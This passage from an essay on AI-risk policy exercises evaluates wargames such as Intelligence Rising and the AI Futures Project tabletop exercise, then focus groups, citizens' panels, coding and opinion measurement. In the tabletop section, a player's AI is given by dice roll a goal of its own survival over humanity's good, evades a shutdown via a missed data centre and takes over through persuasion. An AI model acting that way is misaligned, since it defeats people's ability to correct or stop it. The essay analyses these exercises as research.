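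These purposes can conflict. The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected in reality, partly so that players would conclude that progress might be faster than they had thought. This is a reasonable way to teach people to prepare for surprises, but it makes the game less useful for exploring what will probably happen. And if a facilitator teaches players that races are dangerous and they then say so in the debriefing, the organisers learn that the lesson worked but not what the players believed when they arrived.

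The designers defend the game's pace on the grounds that real progress turned out closer to it than to their own forecasts. This supports the pace they chose, but not the other choices that make the game dramatic, such as the final dice roll for safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it unacceptable that humanity's survival came down to dice in virtually all games that ended in a race, but the designers themselves built the dice roll into the game. Even teams that negotiated a strong treaty and kept to it typically had to roll.

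Persuading people is a legitimate aim, and the designers are open about it. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios for *Seeing the future of AI* that he wanted to take the game to the Trump administration to help it see the need for coordination on AI development. But a client who wants to know what officials already think should ask for a slower version that presents its lessons only after players have recorded their views. Avin and colleagues disclose the fast timeline in every debriefing, but by then players have already made their decisions under it.

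### Giving the AI a player

In Intelligence Rising, the companies build the AI but nobody plays it, and the referee finds out at the end whether it is safe. A person plays the AI in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise.

*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a run in which a dozen people sat around a conference table. Their roles included the American President, his chief of staff and a representative of everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in the group's *AI 2027* scenario. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI. He first rolled dice to determine its values, and the result was that it would choose its own survival over doing what was right for humanity if it had to choose between them.

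Both games use dice to represent uncertainty about whether an AI will be safe. In Intelligence Rising, a roll at the end determines whether the players survive. The AI Futures exercise instead uses a roll at the start to set the AI's goal, and the AI's player has to work out how to pursue it while the humans try to stop it. For example, if the President orders a shutdown, the AI's player can look for a data centre that the order missed.

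A person cannot play something cleverer than a person, and Adler says his plans were probably worse than a superintelligent AI's would be. A win for the humans is therefore only weak evidence that they would be safe. If the AI wins, the result is more worrying, because a more capable system could presumably find the same route, though this depends on whether the referee was right to let the plan work. After one run, a player was impressed by how early an AI could take over through persuasion, but was unsure whether real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercise.

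Players have also tried versions with unusually capable governments. In one run, American leaders took the danger very seriously and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, it was the Chinese leaders who took the danger seriously, and the AIs won. The player who reported both runs thought China had less leverage because the United States had more computing power. That is plausible, but the AI's goals are drawn at random, so they may have differed between the two runs. To compare the governments fairly, organisers would have to give the AI the same goals each time and play each version more than once.

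### Tsunami and relations between states

Tsunami, a game from RAND's centre for the geopolitics of AGI, focuses on national leaders. According to RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), it explores how developing and deploying AGI would affect relations between states, while leaders also deal with economic, military and cultural problems at home.

Tsunami includes deployment, which makes it a useful complement to Intelligence Rising, where players win by safely developing AGI. A government that gets AGI first still has to decide whether to let it replace civil servants, how much of it to share with allies, and what to do if a neighbour feels threatened. Players who expect to face these problems might value winning the race differently. A referee will find these decisions harder to judge, though, because nobody has seen a country adopt AGI and there is little to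 check a ruling against.

### Whether the rules build in the race

Critics could fairly say that teams in Intelligence Rising race because the designers built a race into the game. Teams win by getting ahead, and under the instructions in the slides they must assign all their AI talent to research or products every turn, so they cannot simply stop. Even if all four teams agree to slow down, the referee can have other companies make the next discovery.

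The designers can reply that nothing forces the teams to compete. Teams can put their researchers on safety, share results and sign treaties, and they all lose if anyone deploys unsafe AI. Some players did choose to cooperate on safety. Avin and colleagues found in early games that such cooperation was often necessary for a good outcome, and that it was easier when players started early or recognised a common threat.

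In one online game, the teams spent six in-game years negotiating an agreement to stop most research on more powerful AI. Then China gained so much cyber power that it might have won the game outright. The American team agreed to ignore Alphabet's research on cyber weapons, and Alphabet went further and openly pursued AGI. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons.

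A real government might also break a treaty if a rival were about to gain a decisive advantage, but the players in this game knew exactly how large a lead would be decisive because the rules specified it. One of the American players later wrote that he should have preferred another team's victory to everyone's defeat, and that he had ignored this thought partly to keep the game competitive and fun. He wanted a version that everyone could win together. The person playing China had asked for the role to show the others, whom he expected to be kind and cooperative, how a ruthless rival could exploit them. We can learn little from either player's motives about how the American or Chinese government would behave.

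There are also reasons outside the game to expect a race. A RAND model of competition over AGI suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development until countries and companies have ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. A race is therefore a reasonable starting point for a game, though the model is a simplification too. The races that players then produce are not further evidence that one will happen.

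The games are more informative about how agreements fail. If treaties collapse because nobody can check what Alphabet is doing, for example, that suggests inspections are worth working on, whether or not a race is inevitable. To find out how much the rules matter, designers could have half the groups play the usual game and the other half play a version in which teams may leave researchers idle, treaties can bind other companies, and everyone wins if AI arrives safely. If the second half still raced, the rules would be a much less likely explanation.

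## Focus groups and workshops with people outside government and the AI industry

Most players in the games so far worked in government, security or AI, or were training to. If AI agents brought down a country's payment system, most of the people unable to buy food would work outside these fields. Organisers who want to hear from people like them have to decide whom to invite, and need a format that doesn't require anyone to play a head of state.

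### Choosing participants when a catastrophe could affect anyone

An AI catastrophe could affect the whole population, so asking who would be affected does little to narrow down whom to invite. Organisers have four main ways to choose participants.

| Method | Whom it brings in | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | A rough cross-section of people willing to attend | Small groups, and people who decline |
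| Quotas | Set numbers by age, education, attitude and so on | People who differ in ways nobody set a quota for |
| Organised groups | Unions, charities and campaigns with a position to defend | People for whom no organisation speaks |
| Exposure | People whom the event would hurt first or worst | Everyone else who would pay for prevention |

Organisers who select participants at random usually invite a random sample of the population, then hold a lottery among those who accept (*From Clicks to Consensus*, 2026). People who think AI catastrophe is nonsense, or who find it too frightening to discuss, will probably decline, and quotas for age and gender do not correct for that. *Climate change and the voice of the public* (Jaeger, Kasemir and colleagues, 2000) describes a better approach from Switzerland, where recruiters phoned people at random and made sure that each group was mixed in its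 environmental attitudes as well as in gender, age and education. Recruiters for an AI study could likewise ask people how worried they are about AI, and fill some places at each level of worry.

A lottery can also miss small groups by chance. If 1% of the population depends on medical equipment at home, a random panel of 100 has about a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a panel of 15 has an 86% chance.

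Mason, Tyszczuk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Climate ReAssemblies* that even climate assemblies of 80 to 150 people can fail to represent those whom climate change will hurt most, partly because organisers treat the public as a single group and rely heavily on technical evidence. They held their own workshops in South Yorkshire, where they looked for communities that had little part in the region's climate policy and invited people through local organisations. This method reaches people whom a lottery would miss, but the results don't represent the region as a whole.

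For the payment failure, it would make sense to run both kinds of group and report them separately. Corner-shop owners and people who live from one benefit payment to the next can explain what would go wrong in the first week. A cross-section of the public is the right group to ask how much the country should spend on preventing the failure, because everyone would share the cost.

### A focus group on a failed payment system

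Toth and Hizsnyik recommend focus groups for relatively simple, clearly defined issues. A question like "What would you need if cards and cash machines stopped working for a week?" is about right, whereas "How should the world govern AI?" is too broad.

Suppose the organisers have recruited seven residents for a two-hour session. They write a guide with perhaps six open questions. The first ones ask about the participants' own lives, such as how they pay for things and what they have heard about AI going wrong. The scenario comes later because it will influence every answer that follows it.

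An opening exercise gets everyone involved before the more confident people take over. Jaeger and colleagues split each group in half and had each half make a collage of their region in thirty years. One half assumed that energy use would develop much as it had in the past, and the other that it would fall by 30 to 50%. The halves then presented their collages to each other. An AI version could compare a town that lets AI agents run its banks and clinics with one that doesn't. Organisers should choose the materials carefully. One Swiss group looked for images of catastrophe and complained that its magazines contained mainly "nice and beautiful pictures". Science-fiction magazines would have the opposite problem of containing too many images of catastrophe.

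The moderator then reads out the scenario, here a page about the first three days without payments, and asks for reactions. Most of the useful material comes from follow-up questions. If someone says "they should just switch it off", the moderator asks who "they" are, what "it" is, and what the speaker would put up with while it is off. It also helps to ask separately what people would do themselves and what they would support for everybody. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a person who may refuse to drive more slowly alone but accept a lower speed limit for everyone. Someone who won't give up a chatbot might still vote for a law restricting chatbots.

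At the end, the group lists its points of agreement and disagreement. The moderator returns the discussion to the present and explains what will happen to the notes. Writing down the disagreements makes them harder to leave out of a later summary.

Organisers can also hold a focus group before a bigger exercise, as Toth and Hizsnyik suggest, to find out what people expect from it. If several of the residents ask how diabetics would get insulin, the organisers of a ministerial exercise know they need somebody to play the health minister.

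### What a citizens' panel adds

A citizens' panel (also called an assembly, jury or council, depending on size and country) gives ordinary people time and evidence, and asks them for recommendations. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) describes an assembly in three stages: members learn about the issue, hear from people with different interests and opinions, then deliberate and vote on proposals. A citizens' council, one of the smaller forms, might have 15 members and last a day or two.

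Like a policy exercise, a panel shows what people think after they have absorbed expert material, so it is more useful than a focus group for setting policy but less useful for predicting how a frightened public would behave.

The South Yorkshire assembly on climate met over four weekends in late 2023. Its 100 members shortlisted 33 recommendations and voted to make 14 of them priorities. The regional authority that commissioned the assembly later responded, but a critic quoted by Mason and colleagues found very little in the response that came from the assembly's work.

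Researchers disagree about how far organisers control these panels. *From Clicks to Consensus* summarises research suggesting that elites cannot easily manipulate a panel through how they frame an issue. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) treats dependence on sponsors as the major weakness of citizens' assemblies, because sponsors and organising committees choose the experts and set the priorities. Assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the questions they receive.

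Both could be right. Members asked "How can companies build superhuman AI safely?" may reject every expert's answer and still never discuss whether companies should build it. Organisers can reduce this problem by letting members rewrite the question after the first session and choose some of the witnesses.

### ULYSSES: 52 groups on climate change

The closest large precedent is ULYSSES, a European project of the late 1990s that asked citizens about climate change when most of its effects still seemed remote. Van der Sluijs, in *ULYSSES (Urban Lifestyles, Sustainability, and Integrated Environmental Assessment)*, reports over 400 participants. *Exploring the use of computer models in participatory integrated assessment* (Dahinden, Querol and colleagues, 2000) covers 52 groups in seven European urban regions and Pittsburgh.

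The format was somewhere between a focus group and a citizens' panel. Groups normally met five times, for two and a half hours each time. Some began with collages. In the second session, most saw a computer model of the global climate, and in the third or fourth a model of their own region or lifestyle. One person moderated the discussion and another operated the model, because the pilot phase had shown that separating the jobs worked better. Some groups finished with a written citizens' report. *Citizens' reports on climate strategies* (Querol, Gerger Swartling and colleagues, 2003) lists the questions these reports addressed: what the problem is, what should be done, how, by whom, and what might get in the way. An AI panel could use the same questions.

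Long time horizons were a problem in several cities. The global models ran to 2100, and some older participants said they would neither gain nor suffer from anything the models showed. In Stockholm, the researchers concluded that most people had much more to contribute on local issues than on global ones. AI scenarios set a year or two ahead avoid the problem of long time horizons, but not the difficulty of discussing global issues. A scenario in which the local hospital's computers fail will probably get people talking sooner than one in which international coordination fails.

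Most participants were shocked to learn how uncertain climate science was. According to Dahinden and colleagues, a typical reaction was that such large uncertainties left no reason to continue the discussion. This seems to conflict with the Swiss study, in which groups discussing obstacles to action usually did not mention uncertainty, and with van der Sluijs's report that participants often favoured acting despite it. Perhaps people stopped trusting the model's figures but still believed climate change was dangerous.

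One of the models, TARGETS, presented uncertainty as three contrasting outlooks on the world. Many participants took these for the opinions of real scientists and asked who the scientists were and who paid for their research. The same questions would be sensible in a workshop on AI, because many of the best-informed people work for the companies that build it. An organiser who presents a range of expert opinion should name real experts and their employers.

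Stockholm participants also preferred to talk to an expert who could teach well rather than use any of the models. This is encouraging for AI panels because an expert costs less than a simulation and can answer questions nobody foresaw. In Barcelona, the models could address only about half of the questions participants raised.

### Horror at the disaster, reluctance to pay

The Swiss study belonged to a related project called CLEAR and involved about 100 people in 14 groups. Collages of a high-energy future included graveyards, toxic waste and animals searching for water, and one group put the Titanic at the centre of its collage. Collages of a low-energy future showed children, leisure and nature, and one participant compared that future to paradise. Nearly all the groups called climate change a serious problem, but none advocated a drastic increase in energy prices.

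Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the groups took climate catastrophe seriously but thought it rather unlikely. They reason that what people would give up to avoid a disaster shows how likely they think it is. If two people dread the disaster equally and value warm rooms equally, the one who would accept a colder house must think the disaster more likely.

The principle is sound but hard to apply here. When a participant said that people would not accept higher petrol prices, he was making a prediction about voters, and he then mentioned the German Greens' election troubles. Many participants also expected that society could cut energy use without major economic cost, and people who expect a cheap solution have no reason to offer to pay for an expensive one, however likely they think the disaster is. The researchers could have separated these explanations by asking participants for probabilities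 directly and asking what they would pay if no cheap solution existed.

The same pattern could easily appear with AI. A group might describe a loss of control in horrifying terms, demand that the government prevent it, and then reject a small tax to pay for inspectors. Organisers who ask only how people feel about the catastrophe will overestimate how much action the public would support.

### AI studies: mostly about smaller harms

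Studies in which lay people discuss an AI catastrophe together are hard to find. A partial exception is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports surveys of the audience before and after a public book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Researchers asked how likely people thought an existential catastrophe from AI was (roughly, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), how confident they were and how much priority they gave to preventing it. The researchers note that comparatively little work has examined how audiences with different levels of knowledge respond to arguments and discussion about these risks. However, the event was a talk rather than a focus group, and people who attend a science book talk are not a cross-section of the public.

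Anthropic and OpenAI have also worked with organisers of "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public discussed what they want from AI and how it could better support people. These questions are broad enough that participants could answer both without considering a catastrophe.

The other studies cover more ordinary harms, but several of their methods would also work for catastrophe risks. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) randomly assigned respondents to one of two formats. Some read only about a use of generative AI and had to say what could go wrong, how likely that was and what might follow. Others read a version in which something had already gone wrong. The first format is valuable for catastrophe research because it shows which dangers people think of without prompting. If people who read about AI agents running a bank think only of wrong balances,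 loss of control is probably not yet on their minds.

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) divided 45 participants into three groups, all of which filled in a form about an AI system's uses, benefits and possible harms. One group did so directly, another after reading stories about benefits and harms, and a third after discussing such stories with simulated experts. This design can separate the effect of a story from the effect of discussing it, which most workshops cannot do. But there were only about 15 people per group, and talking with simulated experts is quite different from talking with neighbours.

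*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) describes a study in which lay people read written scenarios and suggested who should do what about the harms. In a second survey, lay people ranked the suggestions, and the researchers used language models to condense the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers. The "who should do what" format suits a catastrophe well, because a minister can't act on a demand to shut down the AI that doesn't say who should do it. The ranking needs more care, because an unpopular suggestion from the one respondent who has worked in a power station may be the best on the list.

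### Letting participants write the scenario

Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and colleagues gave lay people more control by having them write the scenarios. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) applies this method to generative AI in the news. The scenarios are exploratory, meaning that writers describe what could plausibly happen rather than predict what will or plan how to reach a goal. In a later study, *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 people in the United States wrote about personal chatbots. The researchers did not ask participants to write about catastrophes in either study.

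Scenario writing partly answers the complaint that an exercise only returns what its designer put in, because participants choose the danger, the victims and the culprit. Organisers could easily adapt it by specifying that the country has had no working payment system for a week and that AI is somehow involved, then asking people to write how it happened and what their own week was like. Many of the causes would probably come from films, but they would still show something about public perceptions, and the accounts of the week might include practical problems that no specialist had considered.

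Later work used language models to write the scenarios. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), a model writes a story of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, about a harm such as political manipulation or unemployment. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), a model rewrites such stories as if a proposed rule were already law, for example one requiring news publishers to provide tools that identify AI-written articles. The instructions forbid solutions, analysis and characters who reflect on what the events mean. Human scenario writers would do well to follow those instructions too, because interpreting the story is the participants' job.

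Models can produce hundreds of such stories cheaply, so researchers can compare many rules. But each story a model rewrites contains assumptions about how well the rule works. If publishers comply and readers notice the labels in the second story, it will be happier than the first, and people who prefer it are judging those assumptions along with the rule. A referee's rulings raise the same problem, but it is harder to notice here because no referee is present.

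### Animal advocates in Warsaw

Organised groups can use an exercise to test the position and strategy they already have. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw for a wargame about AGI and animal welfare. Sentient Futures, a group that works for the welfare of all sentient beings, had adapted the game from the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise.

The participants played governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media, in roles that matched their expertise. They had three hours for four rounds. The scenario began in January 2029, as China was introducing in its own territory and parts of Africa the "Golden Wing Initiative", an AI-run system for farming caged chickens. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI.

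The advocates' usual methods worked badly. They launched huge campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa, but consumers cared more that the chicken was cheap and available. Vegan employees of an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until AGI made them replaceable and the American government ordered the company to fire them. Alternative proteins did well in most countries outside the United States, largely because governments worried about feeding people in a war. A coalition that advocacy groups had formed early proved essential when funders withdrew and some groups lost their charitable status.

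Sentient Futures rightly treats these events as a starting point for thinking about strategy rather than as predictions. The most solid finding is about the needs of the animal organisations. One participant called them "woefully underprepared" and doubted that any had prepared a proper strategy. This finding is useful regardless of what happens to Chinese chicken exports, and the movement can check it by asking the organisations for their plans.

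The conclusion that traditional campaigning has lost its power is much weaker. None of the roles that Sentient Futures lists is an African consumer, so somebody presumably ruled that the campaigns failed. Campaigns that need years to change public opinion will also do badly in a game that covers those years in an afternoon. The organisers also noticed that every run ended with the United States and China close to war, but all the runs were adapted from the same exercise. Sentient Futures would now direct more of the players' actions towards animals and fewer towards the AI race.

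Another limitation was that people from the animal movement played the meat companies and the governments, so the game showed how advocates imagine their opponents. One participant thought that more cooperation with farming companies to reduce suffering seemed possible, for example on monitoring animals' welfare, but found it unsatisfying to rely on this alone. A former meat-industry manager could have told the group whether such cooperation was realistic. A trade union, patients' charity or other group that wants to test its strategy should invite at least a few people who would try to defeat it.

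### Whether lay people know enough

Many specialists would object that lay people know too little about AI for their views on catastrophe to be worth collecting, and for some questions they are right. Seven residents, for example, cannot work out whether an AI agent could copy itself onto a bank's servers, and their vote on it would be worthless. ULYSSES participants struggled even with models that greatly simplified the systems they represented.

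But policy also depends on questions that expertise cannot settle. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, raises the question of what level of existential risk, if any, a society should accept in pursuit of advanced AI. Two people who agree that the chance of disaster is 1% may still disagree about whether the hope of new medicines justifies it, without either having made a technical mistake.

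*Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) argues that scientists need ethical values throughout the research process, so the values behind research that informs policy should reflect those of the public. For example, an engineer deciding whether a worrying test result should delay a product has to weigh a false alarm against a missed danger, and the people who would live with the consequences might weigh them differently.

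A catastrophe that has never happened has no track record from which to calculate its frequency, so even experts can give only subjective probabilities. Since we measure these by what people would sacrifice, Jaeger and colleagues argue that experts' probabilities are tied to their preferences and that laypeople's probabilities should balance them. This conclusion does not seem to follow, because measuring a belief through choices does not show that wishes distort it, and adding less informed estimates would not necessarily remove a distortion.

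Experts on AI disagree so widely that a government has no single expert view to adopt, which is a better reason not to defer to them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The paper's survey also found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. This might be because learning about AI safety makes people more concerned, or because people who are already concerned are more likely to study it.

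Organisers can ask panel members how much risk they would accept without asking them to decide which expert is right. For example, they can ask whether members would accept a technology that promises cures for several major diseases if it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a national disaster within ten years, then repeat the question with 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The answers stay useful when expert estimates change, because a government can compare the new estimate with the highest risk that members would accept. They will be rough, since few people intuitively grasp the difference between two very small probabilities, and they depend on the benefits offered.

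Participants can still mix up facts and values. The Swiss groups wanted a low-energy society partly because they expected it to be cheap, and many experts disagreed. Jaeger and colleagues reasonably took this as a reason to look for cheap options, but a group's preference for an option does not affect its cost. A panel should hear from someone who can estimate the costs before it votes, and then have the chance to change its mind.

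### Distress, consent and payment

After the Warsaw game, which was about suffering animals, one participant wrote, "The game made me sad." A Zurich participant in ULYSSES said that the uncertainty in science scared her. Sadness after a game like Warsaw's is hardly a sign of harm, and some distress is probably unavoidable when people think seriously about mass death. But movement leaders and officials deal with grim subjects in their work, whereas a random panel will include people who are grieving, anxious or recently out of hospital, and the organisers will not know who they are.

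Participants have to consent to the content of the session as well as to being recorded. Organisers who want to keep the plot secret, so that they can see how people react to each turn, can still reveal the subject and how severe it gets. An invitation might say that the session describes an imaginary disaster in which AI systems cause many deaths, that nobody has to speak, and that anyone can leave at any time without giving a reason. A second member of staff should be free to sit with anyone who leaves. It also helps to end with what people could do to prevent or survive the event, rather than sending them home straight after the worst turn.

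Confidentiality matters because an honest answer to "What would you do in the second week without money?" could be an admission that the speaker would steal. Dahinden and colleagues used pseudonyms for most quotations. In Venice, they took the quotations from a shared diary that every member of the group had approved. This gives participants more control but may leave out remarks they later regret.

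Payment affects who can attend. The Swiss participants received what members of county parliaments get for committee work, which also showed them that the organisers took their contribution seriously. In South Yorkshire, Mason and colleagues paid more than the minimum wage and covered food and travel. An unpaid session will attract retired people and enthusiasts, but not shop workers who would have to give up a shift. Organisers should pay the full amount even to people who leave early, so that distressed participants don't stay because they need the money.

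Participants also need to know what will happen to their recommendations. Mason and colleagues warn that citizens can become disillusioned when the body that commissioned an assembly appears to ignore it or never explains how it will respond. Before sending invitations, organisers can ask the sponsor to commit in writing to answering each recommendation by a set date. If the sponsor refuses, the invitation should say so.

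## Recording what participants say and how taking part changes it

A dozen people talking for two hours produce perhaps 18,000 words, and the published report may cover them in a page. Readers can trust the choice of what to include only if they can follow how it was made.

### From talk to notes

An audio recording is the best record because analysts can return to it when they disagree about what someone said. Text chat is even easier to work with because it produces its own transcript. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, collected complete transcripts this way from 391 groups of three discussing American policy questions online. But typing makes a simulated cabinet meeting less realistic, and officials may refuse to be recorded. Two notetakers working separately are a reasonable substitute, since the points that only one of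 them wrote down show how much a single notetaker would have missed.

The notes should keep apart several things that are easy to run together. Take an invented example from the payment-system crisis:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Words | "I can't support cutting off the banks. The markets would panic by lunchtime." |
| Speaker and role | An academic playing the Treasury Secretary |
| Role's position | Against the shutdown |
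| Reason the speaker gave | Panic in the markets |
| Analyst's inference | She may doubt that AI agents are responsible, because she questioned the evidence earlier |
| Her own view, from a private card | Would accept a shutdown lasting up to a day |

Nobody could work out the last entry from what the academic said, so organisers have to ask, for example by having players fill in a card after each turn with what their office recommends and what they would do themselves. This matters most when the role-play is light, as in RAND's exercises, because players may then switch between their office's view and their own without noticing. The card is better evidence of what the academic thinks than her speech, which shows how she imagines the Treasury.

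Keeping the inference on its own line lets a reader reject it. The analyst might be right that the player doubted the evidence, but if the report states this as her reason and she was actually worried about the markets, a minister could pay for better evidence without addressing her concern. The needs that RAND's notetakers infer from a discussion should carry a similar label, so readers can tell them from the needs players stated.

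### Coding, and how far two coders agree

Analysts then code the record by labelling each passage with the themes it contains. A coding scheme lists the themes and defines each one, ideally with an example that falls just outside the definition. "Distrust of the company", for instance, might cover a player who doubts that an AI company is telling the truth, but not one who only wants stricter regulation. Two coders should independently apply the scheme to the same passages.

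Suppose they code 100 passages for distrust, and each finds it in 30.

| | Coder B marks it | Coder B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A marks it | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A does not | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 passages, which sounds good. But they would often agree even if each had handed out 30 marks at random. Both would mark a passage with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.58. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

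κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This pair's score is middling because both coders saw distrust in only 20 of the 40 passages in the table where at least one of them did.

Raw percentage agreement is even more misleading when a theme is rare. If two coders each mark five passages out of 100 and never choose the same one, they still agree on the 90 that neither marked, but kappa is slightly below zero. Reports should therefore give kappa for each theme that supports a finding.

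When kappa is low, the coders can discuss the disputed passages, rewrite the definition and try it on new passages, since coding the old ones again would mostly test whether they remember the discussion. Two colleagues who helped write the scenario may reach even a perfect kappa because they misread the passages in the same way, so at least one coder should come from outside the team.

Language models can now do much of this work. Li and colleagues had one score every relevant message three times. The scoring scheme, originally written for parliamentary debates, covers things like how well speakers justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments. The researchers compared the model's scores with a second model's and had people check a random 108 messages. An organiser with ten transcripts could manage the same routine.

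Some participants had talked through their views with a chatbot before the discussion, and their groups received higher scores for quality. But the chatbot and the scorer were the same Google model, so the scores might be biased towards the style of argument the chatbot had encouraged. The human checks make this less of a worry, but using an unrelated model as the scorer would have been safer.

### Comparing runs without losing the dissenters

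If one player proposes a back channel to Beijing and nine others endorse it, the transcript contains ten mentions of an idea that one person had. Analysts should therefore count the runs in which a theme came up independently. Because members of a group influence one another, Li and colleagues similarly compared average scores for whole groups.

A simple grid with a row for each theme and a column for each run is enough for most of the comparison between runs. Analysts should record why a cell is empty. One group may have rejected the back channel, another may never have thought of it, and a third may have run out of time. Reporting only that "two of four groups favoured a back channel" omits these differences.

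The grid should also have a column for objections, recording the reason for each objection and whether anyone answered it, so that analysts don't lose a point like the telecommunications warning from one of RAND's groups. When participants comment on the draft report, organisers can ask each dissenter whether it states their objection correctly. Organisers should also check any claim of consensus against the private cards. A group did not have a consensus on a shutdown if nobody opposed it aloud but four of the twelve players opposed it on their cards.

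### How an exercise can create the view it records

Even a perfect transcript contains only what people said after the exercise had begun to influence them. Any of several processes could explain the difference between the private interviews and the workshops in the sea-level study, and each has different implications for interpreting the results.

Participants may change their views because they have learned something. A minister who arrives in favour of a shutdown may drop the idea on hearing how it would affect hospital computers. Policy exercises are meant to produce better-informed views of this kind.

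Group polarisation is the tendency of a group that already leans one way to lean further after discussion. This happens because members hear mostly arguments for the side they favour and don't want to seem less committed than the rest. Polarisation is easy to confuse with convergence, in which members move closer together, and the two can happen at once. If three people rate their support for a shutdown at 4, 5 and 7 out of 7 and all end at 6, the gap between them has closed while the average has risen from 5.3 to 6. Li and colleagues measured convergence and found it in every condition. Discussion narrowed the gap between a group's most extreme members by 0.37 to 0.56 points on a seven-point scale.

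In the same experiment, even people who spent seven minutes writing about their position alone ended up with slightly more extreme views than people who watched an unrelated video. This was one of many exploratory comparisons and only just statistically significant, so the difference may be due to chance. It is still a reason to be careful with questionnaires that ask people to defend their opinions before play.

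Analysts need each participant's answers from before and after the exercise, because individual opinions can change without changing the group's mean or spread. This happens if one player's rating goes from 2 to 6 and another's goes from 6 to 2. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that deliberation can reorganise opinions in ways that standard measures of polarisation may miss, and links the changes to people taking up well-reasoned arguments.

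Deference has a different effect, because people may say things they don't believe. RAND's fourth Robot Insurgency run mixed senior officials with lower-level government staff. If a former cabinet member calls for a shutdown and the others nod, someone reading the notes cannot tell whether they were persuaded or just polite. An easy way to find out is to have everyone write down a recommendation before the senior people speak. The groups in Li and colleagues' experiment were anonymous, which removed rank almost entirely, so their results may not apply to a workshop that includes a minister.

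Participants may also want to please the organiser. If a campaign group spends an afternoon describing how AI could kill everyone and then asks people how worried they are, most will know which answer the group hopes for. Private answers do not solve this if the organiser reads them. An outside researcher can collect the answers anonymously and add a question about an unrelated danger, such as earthquakes. If worry about earthquakes rises as much as worry about AI, the exercise has probably changed people's mood or their use of the scale more than their view of AI.

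### Asking only afterwards

Many evaluations cannot detect any of this because they start after the game. In *ClimarisQ*, Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues (2026) evaluated a climate game with a questionnaire that 77 users completed after playing. The users reported that the game had helped them reflect on trade-offs and uncertainty. They may well be right, but without answers from before the game, the only evidence is their own impression of how they changed.

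A German Environment Agency review of public participation in climate adaptation (Umweltbundesamt, 2017) found very few empirical studies of whether taking part led people to take more precautions themselves.

It also affects Intelligence Rising, the best-known AI game. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) announced an evaluation by Mani and colleagues of how the game affects its players. The evaluation was still forthcoming when the journal version of their own study came out in February 2025, and it does not seem to have appeared since. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so a basic test of whether it works is whether players leave with different views and keep them.

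### A talk on extinction at Harvard

The audience survey mentioned earlier, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did record people's views before the event as well as after. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. A moderator then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys.

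Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
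| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The gradient could reflect learning, since newcomers had the most to learn, or social pressure, if newcomers hold their views less firmly. The paper acknowledges that pressure may have raised the answers, but it treats the accompanying rise in confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. That argument is weak because someone who wanted to agree with the speaker could also report more confidence. Soares was also one of the paper's two authors. The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when an hour of expert argument might have made some people feel that they had known less than they thought.

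Some answers would have changed without any talk. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 17.4% of the people who watched the unrelated video gave a different answer when asked the same question again a few minutes later. Random changes should go in both directions, however, and at Harvard 29 people raised their estimates while only 6 lowered them. Something about the event almost certainly caused the rise, but without a comparison group or a later survey, it is unclear what did or whether the change lasted.

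### A weekend in Styria

*Yes we can?* (Peisker and Schinko, 2023) used a comparison group to study how a workshop changed its participants. In March 2022, 50 residents of Styria, an Austrian state, spent part of a weekend imagining a sustainable future, then worked backwards to the steps it would need by 2040, 2030 and 2025. The organisers had chosen them at random from a larger pool of applicants, within quotas for age, gender, education and type of settlement. Peisker and Schinko surveyed applicants before and after the workshop, and compared the change among 22 who attended with the change among 40 who were not invited. Subtracting one change from the other removes effects common to both groups, such as those of news coverage.

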